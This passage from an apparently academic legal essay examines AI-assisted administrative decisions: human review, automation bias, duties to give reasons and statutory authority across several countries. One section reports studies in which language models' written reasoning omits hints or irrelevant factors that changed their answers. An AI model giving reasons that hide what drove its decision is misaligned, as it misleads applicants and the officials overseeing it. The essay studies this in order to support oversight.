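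UK law now has a similar test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision is based on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person from their data. The Act doesn't specify how long an official must spend on a file or what she must read, though ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

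If the human involvement in a decision is meaningful, the applicant doesn't get the safeguards for significant automated decisions, such as the rights to make representations and contest the result. This gives the public body a reason to exaggerate its officials' role. An applicant may be better off with an openly automated refusal, which she can ask a person to review, than with one that an official has already glanced at and signed.

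The Federal Court of Canada took a much more relaxed view in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023). An Iranian businessman had applied for a work permit to start a lift business in Canada. A visa officer refused him with the help of Chinook, the immigration department's software for displaying and processing applications in bulk. Mr Haghshenas argued that the process was unfair because the software had replaced human judgment.

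The judge rejected this argument. He accepted that artificial intelligence (AI) had assembled some of the officer's material, although the department says that Chinook contains no AI. But he held that an officer had made the decision, and that the important question was whether it was fair and reasonable. He thought that ruling otherwise would put process above substance.

That answer is sensible if Chinook only arranges information on a screen. It is weak as a general rule, because the limits on who may decide are rules about process, so a reasonable decision by the wrong person is still unlawful. The dock labour board in *Barnard* lost on that point. A court that relies on the officer's signature to show that the officer decided is assuming what the claimant disputes.

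### Whether reviewers catch the errors

These legal tests tend to assume that a competent person who looks at a bad recommendation has a fair chance of noticing the problem. Experiments in other fields suggest that the chance is smaller than the tests assume.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which taught them to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Although they knew the subject and had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice was sound.

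Prejudice in a system seems no easier to spot. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people chose between job applicants. They selected applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI help or when the simulated AI had no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, they followed its preference in up to 90% of cases. In a European Commission experiment, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one when making hiring and lending decisions.

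Officials may accept more wrong recommendations when rejecting one takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more of the wrong ones. Paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors.

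People can decide much better with an AI system's help and still be a poor check on its errors. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant was right. People with access to the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. On those figures, an assistant that was right 95% of the time would raise average accuracy by about 23 points.

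The same weakness arises with human advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found that 1,345 Dutch civil servants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. But when people see the advice does seem to matter. Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants in simulated cases and found that wrong AI advice misled them more when they saw it before forming their own view.

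None of these experiments had officials review thousands of real applications over a year. Real consequences could make people more careful, but working conditions could also make them less careful. Experimenters often plant errors in a large share of cases, whereas a good system's errors are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), people searching pictures for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

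### Two officials and 40,000 files

Suppose the debt-waiver office buys a language model that recommends an outcome for every application, and keeps only two of its ten officials to approve the results. Together they have 3,200 working hours a year, or 4.8 minutes per application. A two-page recommendation of 800 words takes more than three minutes to read at an ordinary pace. That leaves about a minute and a half to read the applicant's letter and bank statements and decide whether to approve the recommendation.

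In 5% of cases, or 2,000 a year, the system reaches a result that a senior official who read the whole file would reject. The two officials override the system 80 times a year, so they correct at most 4% of these errors, and at least 1,920 wrong decisions go out with a human signature. The true share corrected is probably lower than 4%, because some overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

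The 80 overrides would mean little without a separate estimate of the system's error rate. If the system made only 100 errors a year, catching 80 would be excellent. The office can estimate the rate by having a senior official decide a random sample of files without seeing the system's recommendations. A sample of 400 files at 24 minutes each would take 160 hours. If the official found 20 errors, the true rate would probably lie between about 3% and 7%. Even at 3%, the system would make 1,200 errors a year, and the overrides would catch fewer than 7% of them.

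An applicant with these figures would have a good case that the two officials' involvement isn't meaningful. The 1936 *Morgan* test requires the decision-maker to appraise the evidence, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that in a minute and a half. The office would answer that its officials make the final decision, which satisfied the UK Supreme Court in *New London College*. But the officials in that case had refused a significant number of the students whose colleges had vouched for them, whereas these two depart from the recommendation in one case in 500.

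In the same 3,200 hours, the two officials could instead properly decide 8,000 applications, a fifth of the total, at 24 minutes each. If they picked those files at random, the files would contain about 400 of the system's errors, and the officials would need to notice only one in five to match the 80 they catch now. They would do better if they chose the files where the system was least certain and read each one before looking at the recommendation. The other 32,000 applicants would get a decision that no official had seen, so the office would need legal authority to let the software make it. The office can avoid asking whether it has that authority while two officials sign everything.

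## What a duty to give reasons asks of an AI decision

The debt-waiver office sends each applicant a letter with the result, whether an official or a language model decided her case. A duty to give reasons requires the office to explain its decision well enough for her to understand and challenge it. A language model can write a clear two-page explanation for each of 40,000 applicants at almost no cost, but a clear explanation can be untrue. Courts usually tell genuine reasons from invented ones by signs that a language model produces automatically.

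### When an authority owes reasons

English law has no general duty to give reasons, so someone who wants them has to rely on a statute or on fairness. The leading case on fairness is *Doody*, a 1993 House of Lords decision on life prisoners' minimum terms. The Home Secretary considered the judges' recommendations when he fixed a term, but didn't explain to the prisoner how he had reached it. Lord Mustill wrote, "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." The Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell prisoners the gist of the judges' advice before he decided, and to give reasons if he departed from the judges' recommended term.

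In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court accepted that fairness can also require reasons for a decision that affects a whole community. Lord Carnwath had in mind planning permissions that councillors grant against their officers' advice, despite substantial public opposition, for projects that depart from important policies. His main justification was that courts need reasons to supervise such decisions effectively. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* asks why the duty doesn't then arise whenever a court could review a decision, which is nearly always. Lord Carnwath limited the duty by saying that judges should fill gaps in the statutory rules only where the case for doing so is particularly strong.

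This restraint stems partly from the burden of giving reasons. In an earlier planning case Sales, then a judge in the Court of Appeal, worried that a duty to give reasons might deter volunteers from serving on councils and slow the planning system. That concern is weaker when software can draft the reasons, so a court could reasonably ask more of an office that uses a language model than of one whose officials write every letter themselves.

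A refused applicant at the debt-waiver office is in much the same position as the prisoners in *Doody*. She knows what she sent and what the office decided, but not how anyone assessed her evidence. An English court would probably require reasons if recovering the debt might force her family out of its home. It might not for a debt of £300, unless the statute required them.

Canadian decision-makers don't always have to give reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case Law in Brief*, a plain-language summary of the 2019 judgment in *Vavilov*, adds that reasons are usually important because people need to understand the decisions that apply to them. In the United States, federal agencies must generally give at least a brief statement of their grounds when they deny a written request. They have a strong incentive to write more, because courts set aside decisions that agencies haven't adequately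 explained.

### What makes reasons adequate

In English law, reasons must be intelligible and must show what the authority concluded on the main disputed issues. They can be short and needn't mention every consideration. A challenge to inadequate reasons succeeds only if they have substantially prejudiced the person bringing it.

Dover's councillors failed even this test. A developer wanted to build 521 homes in an Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty. The council's planning officers recommended 365, to protect the most exposed part of the landscape. The developer said the smaller scheme might not be viable, but the council's own advisers thought it would be. The committee voted for 521. Its minutes recorded a belief that "effective screening" would minimise the harm, although the officers had called landscaping "largely ineffective". Nobody explained why the committee disagreed with its advisers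 about viability or screening. The Supreme Court quashed the permission because the missing explanations left a substantial doubt about whether the councillors had understood the issues.

*Vavilov* requires more of Canadian decision-makers. An official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies, without properly justifying her reading of the law. caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*, a collection of extracts from the judgment, includes the Court's ruling that "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable". Where the law requires reasons, those reasons must themselves justify the decision, and a court must be able to follow them from the evidence to the conclusion. The Court also criticised reasons that repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and then state a conclusion. Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it* describes a later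 judgment, *Pepa v Canada*, that overturned a decision partly because the decision-maker hadn't explained why the precedents it relied on applied to the case.

The American standard comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983). A federal safety agency had dropped a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that the rule might achieve little because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The US Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

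A language model could meet these standards more often than a hurried official does. An official with 24 minutes per file may well write that she has considered all the evidence and doesn't accept that there is undue hardship, which is the kind of letter the Canadian court criticised. A model can produce a better statement of reasons, judged as a piece of writing, by discussing the mother's stroke, adding up the care costs and explaining its finding that the family can still afford £40 a month.

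### What reasons are for

Reasons serve several purposes, and the same explanation can serve one well and another badly.

Reasons inform the person affected by the decision. In *Doody*, Lord Mustill thought it unfair to leave a prisoner guessing about the most important fact in his life, even if he never went to court. The debt-waiver applicant can also act on the reasons. If she learns that the office counted her care costs as optional spending, she can send a doctor's letter and apply again.

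Reasons also let an applicant challenge the decision. Lord Mustill's other argument was that a prisoner who knows only the facts of his crime and the length of his term can hardly tell whether the Home Secretary made a mistake that a court could correct. Reasons have to be accurate to serve this purpose, because an applicant given a false reason will spend her appeal attacking something that didn't affect the result.

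An official who must write reasons may also decide more carefully. Lord Carnwath quoted a code under which councillors should identify their reasons, and have them recorded, before they vote against their officers' advice. A councillor who can't think of a good reason can still change her mind before the vote, but she loses that chance if she writes her reasons afterwards.

The least obvious purpose of giving reasons is to commit the authority in later cases. Lord Carnwath wanted public explanations for controversial permissions partly because they have "lasting relevance for the application of policy in future cases". If the office tells one applicant that it treats the cost of caring for a parent as essential, the next carer can ask for the same treatment.

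### Why courts distrust reasons composed afterwards

Post hoc rationalisation means justifying a decision afterwards with reasons that did not produce it. Sales describes a "marked resistance" to it among English judges, who fear that officials, even in good faith, will shape their explanation to answer the complaint. An authority that had to give reasons at the time of its decision can't normally expand or replace them later, especially if no record from that time supports the new version. The rule has exceptions. For example, courts have been willing to read an authority's later letters when it gave no reasons at first.

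In Dover the council asked to supply its reasons retrospectively. Lord Carnwath refused, noting that it hadn't tried to do so in the three years since it issued the permission. He thought this showed how hard it was to reconstruct a committee's reasoning from its minutes.

American courts reached a similar rule in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), a case about a company reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped the company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during the reorganisation. It relied on principles of fairness developed by judges, but the US Supreme Court found that those principles didn't support the order. The Court held that it made no difference that the Commission might have justified the same order in another way, because a court must assess an agency's order on the grounds that the record shows the agency acted on. The Court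 added that an agency doesn't have to justify its decisions with "artistic refinement".

Judges are stricter about reasons with agencies than with legislatures or lower courts. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds Acts of Congress for reasons Congress never gave, and that appeal courts may affirm a judgment whose reasoning was wrong. A legislature may pass a law without explaining it, but an agency holds power on the condition that it exercises its own judgment, and a lawyer who invents a better argument years later can't exercise that judgment for it.

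The *Chenery* rule still allows an agency to make the same decision again on new grounds. The Commission reconsidered the case and, in the words of the US Supreme Court in 1947, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time the Court upheld the order. Reconsidering the case took the Commission real work, and its members could have changed their minds. A debt-waiver office that lost a case about 1,000 refusals could run them through its model again overnight and send out the same results with better reasons.

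Most of these rules rely on timing, because a court can check when someone wrote a reason much more easily than whether it was the real one. Occasionally a court has enough evidence to judge whether the reason was real. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. He said that the answers would help to enforce voting rights law, but internal documents showed that he had wanted the question well before that reason came up. The Court called the explanation contrived, even though he had given it when he made the decision.

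When a language model makes a decision, the timing of the reasons is no longer useful evidence that the decision was based on them. The model can produce a decision and a full justification within seconds, so the office's log will correctly date the reasons to the time of the decision, but they may have had no influence on it. Sales suggests that courts should be somewhat readier to accept later reasons for automated decisions, because such systems often can't provide reasons at the time without losing speed. That is a fair point about scoring systems, but language models produce explanations immediately, whether or not those explanations are true.

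### Three explanations an AI system can supply

The debt-waiver office could tell an applicant how the system works in general, tell her which facts about her mattered, or give her a written justification of the result. Lawyers often call all three "explanations", which obscures how differently they work.

An account of the system in general would cover what the system is for, what data it uses, who chose its threshold and how often it makes mistakes. It is an effective way to commit the office, because it amounts to a published policy. Writing it also imposes some discipline on the director, who has to decide in advance which kind of error is worse. An applicant could use it to challenge the whole scheme, for instance if she noticed that the form has no field for care costs. But she would learn almost nothing from it about her own refusal, because even a system that is right 95% of the time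 may have been wrong about her.

An account of which facts mattered is more personal. The office might tell her that her hardship score was 43, that the cut-off was 50, and that the score would have been 58 if the system had counted £400 a month in care costs. She would then know what to dispute and what evidence to send. But the system calculates this account after reaching the result, so producing it doesn't make anyone think harder about her case. The account also doesn't commit the office to anything, because it describes only one version of the software and the next may behave differently. It also leaves out whether care costs *should* matter, which is the part of her case that calls for judgment.

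#### The Austrian credit score

European Union law requires something close to this second kind of account. The case of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* began when a mobile phone operator refused someone a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The customer asked how the company had reached its assessment. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, reports that the company said only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this inadequate, and a second court then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

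The Court held that the customer was entitled to a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough to show which personal data the company had used and how. The company couldn't meet this requirement just by handing over an algorithm, which few people could understand, or by describing every step in detail. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The Court also linked the explanation to the customer's rights under the General Data Protection Regulation to comment on an automated decision and contest it.

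Sales distinguishes three sources of opacity: a company may keep a system secret, people may be unable to read its code, or the system may be too complex for anyone to understand. The Court's ruling deals fairly well with the first two. A company can't refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. On the third, the Court held that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining, but the ruling couldn't make a complex system easier to explain.

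The words "actually applied" matter most for language models. A plausible account of how a sensible lender might have judged the customer wouldn't meet that requirement. But the ruling is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing and, like *SCHUFA*, doesn't bind British courts.

What-if explanations can mislead as well. Many changes would usually have altered the result, and whoever writes the letter chooses which to mention. The office could truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got her waiver if her income had been £200 lower, without mentioning that she would also have got it with a different postcode.

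#### The written justification

Among AI systems, only a language model can supply a written justification, which is the form of explanation that looks most like what the law requires. It applies the test of undue hardship to the applicant's circumstances and explains why the result is right. It informs her better than a score does, but whether it helps her challenge the decision depends on whether it is true.

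It is doubtful whether the model's reasons can commit the office. Suppose the office sends one letter saying that caring for a parent at home counts as essential spending, and another saying that it doesn't, because a brother could contribute. If the office stands by every such statement, its model is making thousands of small policies that no official chose. If it disowns them, the next carer can't rely on what the last one was told. The office could avoid this by having an official approve each general statement before the model uses it in letters, but the model would then only explain the office's policy, not develop its own.

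The effect on the quality of the decision is also uncertain. Many language models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers have spent several years testing whether the answer depends on that working. If it does, the model is in a similar position to the councillor who has to find her reasons before she votes.

### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

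Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes early experiments in which researchers biased a question, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or changing the order of the options. The bias changed the models' answers without any corresponding change in the reasoning they gave. Other researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with meaningless filler, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't needed the reasoning.

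In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models built to reason at length. They asked the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Rates were often below 20% for some kinds of hint, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises the study as finding that models revealed the hint in only 1–20% of cases.

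Later results vary widely. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. That paper also cites a study in which a standard training method, rewarding only correct answers, lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. A buyer who chooses the most accurate model may therefore not get the most truthful reasons.

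Suppose an applicant's postcode, which should be irrelevant, changes the result to a refusal in 1,000 of the debt-waiver office's cases. If the office's model disclosed such influences at the lowest rate in Young's study, about 600 of the refusal letters would omit the postcode and give a respectable reason instead. At the highest rate, about 100 would. The study used test questions rather than benefit claims, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the problem, and a newer model might do better or worse.

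The percentages also depend on how faithfulness is measured. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how sensitive they are to the choice of classifier, the program that judges whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges the hint. A model that mentions a professor's opinion in passing may count as faithful under one classifier but not another. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the reasoning and the final answer can also differ in open-weight models. An applicant sees only the letter, so if a model acknowledged the postcode in its reasoning but not in the letter, only the office could find that acknowledgement.

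In 2025, Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of the evaluation organisation METR made the best case for optimism, arguing that a chain of thought can be highly informative even if it fails these tests. A model can follow a simple hint without any working, so it doesn't have to write the hint down, but when a task is hard enough to require several steps, the model usually has to write them out. By that argument, the arithmetic a model shows about care costs is probably the arithmetic it used. The risk of omission is greatest for simple influences, such as a postcode or a foreign surname, which are also the main concern of discrimination law.

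An office can test a model's reasons, as well as its results, by changing one fact in a file and running the model again. Suppose 200 letters give savings above £2,000 as the main reason for refusal. The office removes the savings from each file and runs the model several more times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If 150 of the refusals become waivers, those refusals depended on the savings. The other 50 need a closer look, since the applicants may have had a second good ground for refusal, or the letters may have given the wrong reason. This evidence doesn't depend on the model's own explanation, and it comes close to the what-if information that the Court of Justice had in mind.

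### AI-drafted rules and studies that didn't exist

Reasons matter at least as much when an agency makes a rule for everyone. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model, and that its general counsel had told staff the department wanted "good enough" rules. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) described increasing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

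*State Farm* requires an agency to have examined the data and considered the obvious alternatives. It doesn't prevent the agency from using AI to draft a rule, just as it doesn't prevent it from using junior staff. A model could summarise 10,000 public comments and reply to each, which would look like a very thorough explanation. But if nobody with authority had considered the objections, the published reasons wouldn't be the agency's actual grounds for acting, and opponents could use *Chenery* to challenge the rule. They would still have to find out what had happened. In the humanities grants case, it took a court order to reveal that staff had used ChatGPT.

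A court can fault a policy without knowing how officials wrote it, as a dispute over health grants shows. The US health department spends about $101 million a year on local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. In 2026 it changed the grant programme to favour abstinence over contraception and, as K-12 Dive reported, told 53 of the 66 grant recipients that it would cancel their funding. Two counties and several other organisations sued. In late summer Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the new policy as "likely arbitrary and capricious". He accepted that the administration could form its own views about teenage pregnancy, but said it could not impose them on grant recipients in a way that was "unreasonable or unexplained". He didn't restore the cancelled grants, because another court may have jurisdiction over the money.

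The department's grant documents cited seven articles. According to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026), the judge found that two appeared to be invented and that three others weren't in the journals named. He called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is an inference from the citations, not a finding that anyone at the department had used AI. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) overstates the ruling in its headline. The order it describes suspends a grant policy but doesn't tell the department to stop using AI. The legal problem would have been the same if an employee had made the studies up.

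The judge could identify this fault because anyone can look up a journal article. The duty to give reasons works well when outsiders can check the claims. It would have been much harder to object to a document that cited seven genuine, relevant studies that a model had found after officials had settled on the policy.

### Whether officials' reasons are any better

Officials often decide first and find their reasons later, so it may seem unfair to expect more of a machine. Psychologists have good evidence that people find reasons afterwards without noticing. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, many explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features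 that only the rejected face had.

The law doesn't require proof that the reasons given for a decision are the ones the decision-makers actually had. When a planning committee follows its officers' recommendation, English courts normally infer that the councillors agreed with the officers' report, even if none of them gave a reason. Lord Carnwath approved of this inference in *Dover*. A public body could argue that an official who approves a model's draft adopts its reasons in the same way.

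The argument has some force, but the inference about councillors depends on their having had the report before they voted, and contrary evidence can rebut it. Lord Carnwath also wrote that decision-makers must allow themselves enough time to understand the relevant information. An official who has 4.8 minutes per file, and spends most of that time reading the draft, may agree with its conclusion without being able to adopt its reasoning.

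The usual reply is that a person who gives reasons can be questioned about them and can change the decision. In *Doody*, Lord Mustill objected partly that the prisoner had "no dialogue" with the Home Secretary. He also wrote that fairness will often require a chance to make representations, sometimes after a decision, to get it changed. Suppose an official refuses a waiver to the applicant with £2,500 put aside for her husband's funeral, and gives her savings as the reason. The official can learn what the savings are for, accept that the reason was bad, grant the waiver and treat the next widow differently. It doesn't matter much whether the savings were what originally moved the official, because the applicant can answer the stated reason and the official has the authority to act on her answer.

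A language model can respond to new information too, at any hour and without becoming defensive. But when an applicant asks why it refused her, it generates a new explanation, which may be no more faithful to how it reached the decision than the first. It may also give way to anyone who pushes hard enough, which would favour confident applicants over those with the best case. Even a good answer doesn't change the refusal unless the office lets the model reopen decisions, which again raises the question of whether the office may delegate them.

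In practice, few applicants question an official. Courts seldom allow it, and a telephone line staffed by people who can only read the letter aloud provides no dialogue. The reply therefore applies only to an office that gives someone the time and authority to discuss a refusal. Sales proposes that courts examine later reasons with particular care when the official accountable for a system can't explain its decision herself. If the widow telephones and the official who answers can't say why funeral savings should count against her, that official has no reason of her own for the refusal and ought to decide the case again.

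## What legislatures allow to be automated

The limits on subdelegation and fettering rest largely on what courts think the legislature wanted, so a clear statute usually overrides them. If Parliament provided that a computer may decide applications on the debt-waiver office's behalf, that would settle who had authority to decide. The decisions software may make therefore depend mainly on what legislatures have authorised, and on whether anything stops them from authorising more.

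### The American limits

The US Constitution only loosely limits what Congress may delegate. A 1922 Act let the president raise or lower import duties to equalise the costs of producing goods at home and abroad. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer argued that only Congress could do that. The Supreme Court upheld the increase in *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v United States* (1928) because the aim of equalising costs gave the president enough guidance. The decision is the source of the "intelligible principle" test.

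The Supreme Court has found an intelligible principle missing in only two cases, both in 1935. A power to waive debts where recovery would cause undue hardship would easily pass this test. The test concerns the instructions Congress gives, so it is little help to someone who objects that the recipient is a machine. That person might have a stronger argument under the rules on appointing federal officers, since a court could hold that nobody can appoint a program to an office with significant authority.

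The major questions doctrine limits agencies more than it limits Congress. It requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *Biden v Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held, relying partly on the doctrine, that the Education Secretary's emergency power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not allow him to cancel about $430 billion of debt. A court might similarly hold that a general power to administer a national benefit does not allow a department to let a language model decide every claim. Automating decisions in an office with 40,000 files would hardly raise a question of that size, and in either case Congress could authorise the automation in one clear sentence.

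*FCC v Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned how much Congress may leave to an agency and how much the agency may leave to a private company. American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate or cap, but told the FCC to raise what was "sufficient" and gave it criteria for choosing which services to subsidise. The FCC relied on a private non-profit company to forecast the fund's costs every quarter, and based the charge on those forecasts. A federal appeals court ruled that the two delegations together were unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three.

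Justice Kagan's majority opinion read "sufficient" to mean that the FCC had to raise enough to fund the subsidies needed, but no more. The company's role was acceptable because the company worked under the FCC, which appointed its board and could change its forecasts. FCC rules also barred the company from making policy or interpreting unclear provisions, and anyone who disputed its decisions could ask the FCC to review them afresh.

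In practice the FCC exercised little of this control. Under its rules, the forecasts count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, and the challengers complained that the agency was a rubber stamp. The majority cared more about who had the authority to decide than about how often they used it. An agency could therefore make much the same argument for using a model to forecast costs. The argument wouldn't cover using a model to interpret "undue hardship", because the FCC's rules kept that kind of interpretation from the company.

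### Parliament at Westminster

UK courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much discretion or for delegating it to a machine. They may declare an Act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but it remains in force until Parliament changes it.

In the UK, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows decisions that belong to the Secretary of State to be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". This extends the Carltona principle to machines for much of the benefits system, with no exception for discretionary decisions. If a department relied on the section to let a language model decide who deserves leniency, a claimant could argue that Parliament never contemplated this, since benefits computers in 1998 mostly did arithmetic. However, the section's fairly plain wording would count against her. The UK's 2025 data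 Act mostly attaches safeguards to significant automated decisions instead of forbidding them.

### Germany's line at discretion

Germany's general rule, section 35a of its federal Administrative Procedure Act, has since 2017 let an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Under this rule, the debt-waiver office could not fully automate its decisions, because the word "may" gives it discretion. The phrase "undue hardship" alone might not prevent full automation, because German courts usually decide for themselves what such a phrase requires and leave officials no margin of judgment in the legal sense.

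The rule has large gaps. It applies only when no person takes part in the decision, so software may still recommend a result to an official who signs it. It is also an ordinary statute, so other legislation can depart from it. Germany's code on social benefits allows full automation whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, but the authority must take account of relevant facts a person supplies that the automatic procedure wouldn't have picked up, such as a mother's stroke.

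A ban on automating discretion also gives governments a reason to abolish the discretion. Suppose a ministry wants to automate debt waivers and persuades Parliament to replace "may waive a debt where recovery would cause undue hardship" with "must waive a debt if the applicant's savings are below £2,000". The German rule would now allow the software. A widow with £2,500 saved for her husband's funeral is worse off than if a model had exercised the old discretion, because the law no longer lets anyone waive her debt.

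### Treating a computer's output as an official's decision

Australian statutes often use a deeming provision, which treats something as true for legal purposes whether or not it is. Social security legislation, for example, lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. This avoids the difficulty in *Pintarich*, since a decision exists in law even if no official went through a mental process. It also gives people an official to sue, which matters because the Australian Constitution guarantees access to the High Court for certain remedies against "an officer of the Commonwealth", and a program isn't one.

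The Office of Parliamentary Counsel made this approach standard in its drafting guidance, updated in March 2026. A system that makes a decision under legislation needs express authority, and the legislation must identify, by position or title, a natural person who is ultimately responsible. Agencies should also take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for power to automate a discretion or an evaluative judgment. The Office warns them that Senate committees will check whether a system might fetter a discretion by applying fixed criteria inflexibly.

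A deeming provision, which treats a machine's decision as an official's, settles who made the decision but does not make it lawful. To remove the fettering problem too, the legislature has to authorise both the use of the machine and its rigid application of rules.

### Australia's disability insurance Act

In 2026 the Australian Parliament did something close to that for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disability. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), and the government mainly wanted to slow the growth in its cost. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The automation provisions were due to take effect a week later.

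These provisions let the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computer programs to take administrative action on their behalf. They expressly cover action that involves "a discretion being exercised", an evaluative judgment or "a state of mind being formed", such as being satisfied that a claim meets the requirements. The program's action counts for all purposes as the chief executive's.

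The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's account of the bill as it stood in July, describes a much narrower power than those words suggest. Before a program can make an evaluative determination, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument" that lists circumstances and the result that must always follow from each. The chief executive must be satisfied that the circumstances are objective enough for a program to identify. A person decides any case outside the list. For example, a program might approve a claim for equipment if the item is cheap, appears on an approved list and fits the participant's existing plan.

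Suppose the debt-waiver office worked under the same law. Under its instrument, a program might grant every waiver where the debt is below £500 and the applicant's income is below £15,000, refuse every applicant with savings above £10,000, and send everyone else to an official. The director would make the judgment in advance, and the program would only check which group an applicant belongs to. This mostly automates a policy. A language model that weighed each letter on its merits wouldn't be following such a list.

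The word "always" means, though, that an applicant with savings of £11,000 is refused whatever she writes in her letter, because her case falls within the list and so doesn't go to an official. *British Oxygen* required an authority to listen to anyone with something new to say, but this law appears to permit automated refusals without that step. The director could avoid the problem by listing only grounds for approval, but the law leaves that choice to her.

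The requirement that circumstances be objective may also weaken, because it depends partly on what a program can identify. In 2016 no program could have read a letter and established that the applicant's mother had moved in after a stroke. A language model can do this, and a chief executive might soon be satisfied that a model can also identify "no family support available". The list could then contain conditions that read like facts but take a good deal of judgment to apply.

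#### The government's case

The government's best argument for automation is the volume of claims. The agency processes over 660,000 a day, and the memorandum says it could not do so manually. At one minute per claim, the work would take nearly 1,500 people a full day, every day. Many of the checks are simple, such as whether someone submitted a claim on time or whether paying it would exceed the participant's budget. Even these are evaluative in law, because the chief executive has to be "satisfied" of the answer.

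The Act itself lists only four provisions for automation. Three concern claims and payments, and the government intends to use the fourth to sort supports into groups. The minister can add other provisions by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. If a provision involves evaluative determinations, the minister must first be satisfied that adding it is appropriate. The government is considering automated checks of applicants' age and residency. It left the new support planning system off the list because it hadn't yet worked out what part software should play.

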